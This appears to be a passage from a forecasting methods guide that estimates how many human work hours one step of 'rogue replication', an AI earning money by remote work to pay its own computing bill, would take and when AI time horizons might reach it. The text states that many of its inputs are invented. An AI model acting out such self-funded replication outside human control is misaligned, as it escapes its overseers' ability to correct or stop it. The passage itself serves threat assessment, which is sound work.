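Each method gives an estimate of how long a step takes, with its own errors. To combine the estimates, the estimator checks that they are all for the same step and the same worker, corrects the biases for which there is evidence, and averages the results on the log scale. The range must be wide enough to allow for errors the methods share, and the estimator should report it with the reasons for its width.

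### Checking that the numbers belong together

For the example step, the North Korean workers' earnings gave 3,500 hours and the calculation gave 6,000. Suppose that experts put the total at 12,000 hours. All three estimates assume a computing bill of $200,000, which, like the experts' figure, is invented. The three small businesses gave 4,600 hours, but they only had to earn $120,000, so their figure shouldn't be averaged with the others. Scaling it up in proportion to the bill gives about 7,700 hours, but planning and account closures may not grow with the bill, so it is better to leave the scaled figure out of the average and use it as a check.

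The estimates must also cover the same kinds of labour. The 3,500 hours leave out the North Korean workers' helpers and managers. Including them, at the invented ratio of one for every two workers, would raise the figure to 5,300 and the average of the three methods by about 14%. The example keeps 3,500, but the estimator should mention the omission.

A very large gap between two methods' estimates suggests that the methods measured different things. If two estimates each have a sigma of 1.1 and their errors are unrelated, they will differ by more than a factor of 21 only about 5% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that factor falls to about nine. Microsoft's and Gruber's headcounts for SolarWinds differ by a factor of 200, so an estimator should find out what each headcount includes before averaging the two. In the example, the highest estimate is only 3.4 times the lowest.

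### The average and its range

The geometric mean of the three estimates is

(3,500 × 6,000 × 12,000)^(1/3) ≈ 6,300 hours.

The ordinary average is about 7,200 hours and the median is 6,000, so the choice hardly matters here. If the experts had said 120,000 hours, it would matter, because the ordinary average would be 43,000 and the geometric mean 14,000. *Computational Design and Evaluation Methods for Empowering Non-Experts in Digital Fabrication* (2020) cites studies in which the median or geometric mean was more accurate than the ordinary average, although no method was consistently best in its own tests with online workers.

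Suppose each estimate has a sigma of 1.1, which is between the 1.05 METR measured for its researchers and the 1.15 implied by the calculation's factor of 4.4. The formula for averaging several experts also works for several methods, and gives these ranges.

| Correlation between any two methods' errors | Sigma of the average | 80% fall within a factor of | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 2,800–14,000 hours |
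| 0.5 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2,000–20,000 hours |
| 1 | 1.10 | 4.1 | 1,500–26,000 hours |

With the wider sigma of 1.5 for steps that take months, a correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 4.8 and a range of 1,300 to 30,000 hours.

### Why the methods share errors

The row with a correlation of 0.5 is the most reasonable of the three, mainly because all the methods use the same computing bill. If the true bill is three times as large, all three estimates are too low by about the same factor. If the 80% range for the bill is a factor of three either way, its sigma is 0.86. Its variance, 0.86², is about 0.6 of each estimate's variance, 1.1², so the bill alone would produce a correlation of around 0.6. The estimator could remove this error by fixing the bill in the description, but the hours would then apply only to an AI system with that bill.

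The methods also all assume that the worker can use a legal identity. The North Korean workers had stolen identities, the calculation uses freelancers' pay rates, and the experts mostly know about people who can open a bank account. If living without a legal identity is much harder than expected, all three estimates are too low.

Measured correlations between errors vary a lot. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compared three experts' errors on questions with known answers and found correlations of −0.63, −0.02 and 0.68 between pairs of experts. The experts also met to agree on joint answers, and the errors in those answers had correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with two of the experts' own errors. Three people are too few to establish a typical value, and errors from different estimation methods may be correlated differently from people's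 errors. But the result is a good reason not to assume that discussion removes shared errors.

With a correlation of 0.5, a fourth method would narrow the factor in the example only from 3.2 to 3.0. Improving the estimate of the bill would help more.

Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. METR estimated how much labour people had put into a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, but METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain. That caution seems right, since both methods could have missed the same unrecorded work.

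The three estimates in the example are also fairly close together. If their errors were independent, they would be at least this close about 27% of the time, compared with 47% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Their closeness is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Converting hours into dates

The step requires a time horizon shorter than 6,300 hours, because most of those hours go to short jobs that different workers could do. For the longest indivisible part, the invented inputs gave 154 hours from experts and 100 from calculation, with a geometric mean of about 124. With the same sigma and correlation as before, the 80% range extends a factor of 3.4 either side of that mean, from about 37 to 420 hours.

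If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, an error in the hours moves the forecast date by

shift = doubling time × log₂(ratio of hours).

A sixteenfold range spans four doublings, which take 16 months if horizons double every four months and 28 months if they double every seven. The range of 37 to 420 hours spans about 3.5 doublings, which take 14 or 25 months at those rates. Mistaking the total of 6,300 hours for the required horizon would delay the forecast by 23 or 40 months.

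Both doubling times have some support. A main author of METR's original paper puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, while Newsroom America gives four months for the original plot. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

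Estimating a date also requires a starting horizon, which may be as uncertain as the step's hours. A working week is about 40 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, which suggests a horizon of three hours at most. The table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach the length of the longest indivisible part.

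| Length of the longest part | Start at 40 hours, doubling every 4 months | Start at 40 hours, doubling every 7 months | Start at 3 hours, doubling every 4 months | Start at 3 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 hours (low) | Already reached | Already reached | 14 | 25 |
| 124 hours (middle) | 7 | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| 420 hours (high) | 14 | 24 | 29 | 50 |

Even if we knew that the longest part took exactly 124 hours, the estimate would still range from 7 to 38 months. The three-hour starting point may understate what AI can do, because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while the 40-hour one may overstate it, because it comes from tasks that are easier to check than running a business.

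Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is also growing. His main comparison uses the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time, so his ratios don't apply to a 50% horizon. OpenAI's figures do show fast progress on real work. In March its agents completed 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If OpenAI judged task lengths the same way throughout, the length of task its agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

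### How far the trend goes beyond the data

METR's time horizons from the first half of 2026 were based on tasks of at most 30 hours. The high estimate for the longest part, 420 hours, is 14 times that limit, and the 6,300-hour total is 210 times that limit. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

METR's curve is already unstable near the limit. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its results. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and there were too few long tasks to correct it. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the model's estimated horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

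The METR author who described the long-run trend calls speculation about the effects of months- or years-long horizons "fraught".

In the same METR post, he says nobody has defined precisely which tasks such a horizon would cover, so different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. He also points to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project that includes a number for how quickly each further doubling becomes easier or harder. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. That is a difference of 22 years, compared with 14 to 25 months for the uncertainty in the example's hours.

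The doubling time could also shorten. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the figure might exaggerate real progress because it came from tasks that are easy to check. An estimator who shortens the doubling time for this reason should first confirm that the trend doesn't already include the faster months.

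The estimator should therefore state the date as conditional on the starting horizon and doubling time, and give both values next to it. The estimator should keep the estimate of hours separate, because it will still be useful if the trend changes.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs enough information to redo the calculation and disagree with a particular part of it. For the total in the example, the reviewer needs the following.

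| What to ask for | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Step description | The start, finish and success test written earlier, but with a bill of $200,000 instead of $120,000 |
| Reference worker | A freelancer with about five years' experience, no clients, no usable legal identity and no AI assistant |
| Each method's result before averaging | Past campaigns 3,500 hours, calculation 6,000, experts 12,000 (invented) |
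| Corrections | None. Counting helpers and managers might raise the first figure to 5,300 |
| Excluded cases | Three invented businesses, because they had a smaller bill; a news report of "thousands" of North Korean workers, because prosecutors tied the revenue to 130 |
| Sigma and correlation | 1.1 and 0.5, both judgements |
| Observation that would change the estimate | Time logs showing that similar freelancers spend two unpaid hours for every paid one. This would double the calculated figure and raise the average to about 8,000 hours |

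Listing the separate results shows how much they disagree, which an average can hide. For example, estimates of 60 and 660,000 hours would also have a geometric mean of about 6,300. Listing the excluded cases lets the reviewer check whether the estimator dropped inconvenient ones. Here, adding the businesses' scaled figure of 7,700 hours would raise the average only to about 6,600.

The last entry should describe something that someone could realistically find out and how far that finding would move the estimate. "More research" is too vague to be useful.

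### Repairing a badly reported estimate

Suppose a forecaster summarises the example like this:

> Experts believe rogue replication would take an AI 6,316 hours, so at current rates it will be possible in April 2029.

The forecaster got the arithmetic right but almost everything else wrong. The number is the geometric mean before rounding, and the date follows from a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026 that doubles every four months. However, only one of the three methods used experts. The hours are human working time, not the time an AI system would take, and they cover only one step of rogue replication. The forecaster also compared the total with the time horizon, gave no range, and left out the assumptions behind the date.

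A better version would be:

One step of rogue replication is earning $200,000 from remote work to pay for a year of computing. This would take an experienced freelancer without a usable legal identity about 6,300 hours, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 20,000 hours. The longest part that nobody has found a way to split would take about 120 hours, with a range of 37 to 420 hours. If AI systems have a 40-hour horizon for this kind of work in November 2026, and it doubles every four to seven months, it will reach 120 hours in the second half of 2027 or slightly earlier. If the horizon is instead three hours in November 2026, it will reach 120 hours 15 to 26 months later than that. All the inputs except the North Korean workers' earnings and the AI trends are invented.

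The repaired version is much longer, but shortening it would lose either the range or the condition on the date. Even then, it gives only the point at which an AI system would have about an even chance of succeeding at the hardest part of one step.

### When to give only a minimum

Sometimes the evidence supports a minimum but no middle estimate, for example when past projects covered only part of the step or everyone who attempted it was stopped.

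Failed attempts can also establish a minimum. Suppose four people like the reference worker each spend 300 hours on a task and none of them finishes. If the median time were 300 hours or less, each would have had at least an even chance of finishing, so the chance that all four would fail would be at most (1/2)^4, or about 6%. It is then fair to conclude that the median is probably more than 300 hours, provided they didn't fail for unrelated reasons. Doubling 300 to get a middle estimate would be a guess.

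A minimum for the total hours does not set a minimum for the required time horizon. If there is serious doubt whether the reference worker could ever finish, as with conquering an empire, the estimator should not give a figure in hours.

### When to time people instead

Timing people on part of a step is worthwhile when that part causes much of the uncertainty and people can do it safely and legally. The METR author calls creating and timing tasks "super expensive", so it makes sense to estimate beforehand how much this would narrow the range.

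In the example, weekly planning time is uncertain by a factor of three and the share that depends on memory by a factor of two, so the calculated length of the longest indivisible part is uncertain by a factor of 3.7. If four freelancers kept time logs, and their planning times varied as much as METR's timed attempts, their average would give weekly planning time to within a factor of 1.6. That would reduce the combined factor to 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, the range of dates would shrink by about five months.

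The estimator couldn't tell from the logs how much of the planning depends on memory, which the freelancers and fraud investigators disagreed about. To test this, the estimator could have people run a small business for several weeks using a mock payment company that closes accounts under rules they aren't told. New people would then take over with only their predecessors' notes, and the estimator would record how long they took to make equally good decisions. If they caught up within an hour or two, most of the planning would be divisible.

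People should start such a trial without knowing which approach works. Contributors to the model-training contest told METR in interviews that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. Telling people the right approach at the start would leave those hours out.
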